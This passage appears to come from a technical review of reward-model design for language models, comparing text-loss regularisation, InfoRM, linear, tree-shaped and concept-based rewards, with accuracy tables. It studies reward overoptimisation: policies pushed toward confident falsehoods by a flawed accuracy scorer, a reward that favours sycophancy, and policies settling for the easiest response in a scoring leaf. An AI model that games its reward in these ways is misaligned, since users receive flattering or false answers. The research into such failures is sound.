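| Reward model | Training pairs | Held-out | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
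|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| With text loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Frozen features | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| With text loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

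The text loss helped most on HHH-Alignment, and with 40,000 pairs it beat ordinary training with 400,000 on both unfamiliar tests. Freezing the features, the tightest constraint in the table, gave the worst results. Ten times as much data barely changed those results, which suggests that the small network could not extract the relevant distinctions from the pretrained features.

The text loss also reduced overoptimisation. In best-of-n selection with up to 405 candidates, 7-billion-parameter reward models with the text loss reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for ordinary ones. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, the gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

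It isn't obvious that adding a text loss makes the reward simpler. Predicting text requires a representation that keeps a great deal of information about the input, whereas InfoRM encourages the model to discard information. The reward model might be simple relative to the pretrained model, because describing the changes to that model might take fewer bits, but Yang and colleagues did not measure this. The text loss also gives the model more to learn from, since it has to predict what preferred responses say as well as rank them.

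### Linear, tree-shaped and concept-based rewards

A developer can instead restrict the form of the reward function. One option is a linear reward over named attributes, such as

r = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × clarity + 0.2 × brevity

People can read the weights, which is how they found that the reward fitted to Gemma's judgements gives sycophancy a positive weight. If every attribute runs from 0 to 1, the score can never exceed 1, so it can't keep rising as an unrestricted linear reward does.

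This reward is short only if we leave out the models that measure its attributes. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and the accuracy model gives a confident falsehood 0.9 instead of 0.1, the reward is 0.4 too high, and training will push the policy towards such falsehoods. A fixed weight on brevity also favours short answers even when the user wants a long one. Replacing brevity with "as long as the user wanted" solves that, but the model that scores this attribute then has to make the hard judgement of what length the user wanted.

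A decision tree can express the condition directly, by first testing whether the prompt calls for a short answer. Bewley and Lecue, and Kalra and Brown, have proposed learning tree-shaped rewards. Every response that reaches the same end point, or leaf, gets the same score, so the score levels off outside the training data. But a policy gets no extra reward for improving a response within a leaf, so the easiest response in the highest-scoring leaf scores as well as the best response there.

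Limiting a tree's size can remove rare considerations, as InfoRM's penalty can. Suppose a tree has room for only one more question. Asking which response is longer might raise accuracy from 50% to 59%, while asking about dangerous instructions, as in the earlier example, adds 0.05 points. A procedure that picks the most accurate tree will choose the question about length.

Concept-bottleneck rewards rate a response on a list of concepts that people can name, then compute the score only from those ratings. Sparse-feature rewards start from patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in the language model, which people interpret afterwards. In both cases a developer can inspect the list and set an unwanted weight to zero. This works only if the labels are accurate. For example, a "clarity" concept that partly measures length will still reward length after the developer has removed the length concept.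 A consideration missing from the list can affect the score only through another concept that partly measures it.

How well such a reward model works therefore depends heavily on which features are on the list. The 84 features that Verhoeven and colleagues used left much of the variance in held-out results unexplained, so a reward built from similar features would probably miss a lot. But one well-chosen input can help a great deal, as "scratched" did in the robot task of Tien and colleagues.

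### Simplicity or better features?

InfoRM, the sum-to-zero penalty and the text loss all improved results on unfamiliar data, but simplicity in general is a poor explanation for this because they don't make the reward simpler in any shared sense. InfoRM reduces the information a model keeps about its input, while the text loss works against such a reduction. The sum-to-zero penalty increased the effective rank on training data.

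Better features are a more convincing explanation of why the text loss helps. Pretrained features were not enough by themselves in the frozen model, and the ordinary model, which adapted them without restraint, generalised less well. The text loss lets training adapt the features while keeping them useful for predicting language. The other two methods seem to work partly by weakening the influence of common cues such as length and style. For InfoRM, that could be a benefit of compression itself, at least when those cues are only weakly related to the labels.

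Yang and colleagues came closest to testing simplicity alone when they compared a linear reward layer with a small nonlinear network, using the same pretrained model, data and text loss for both. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for the two text losses they compared. The second loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

| Base model and training pairs | Text loss | Linear layer | Nonlinear layer |
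|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Preferred response only | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Preferred response only | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | Preferred response only | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | Preferred response only | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Preferred against rejected | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | Preferred against rejected | 70.2% | 70.2% |
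| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | Preferred against rejected | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | Preferred against rejected | 78.3% | 78.0% |

The simpler layer did better in four cases and worse in three, and its largest deficit was bigger than its largest gain. Training also adapts the features to the layer above them, so even this comparison doesn't fully isolate simplicity. With Mistral and 40,000 pairs, all four versions scored at least 77.8%, against 68.2% for the ordinary reward model. Adding a text loss mattered far more there than the choice of layer.
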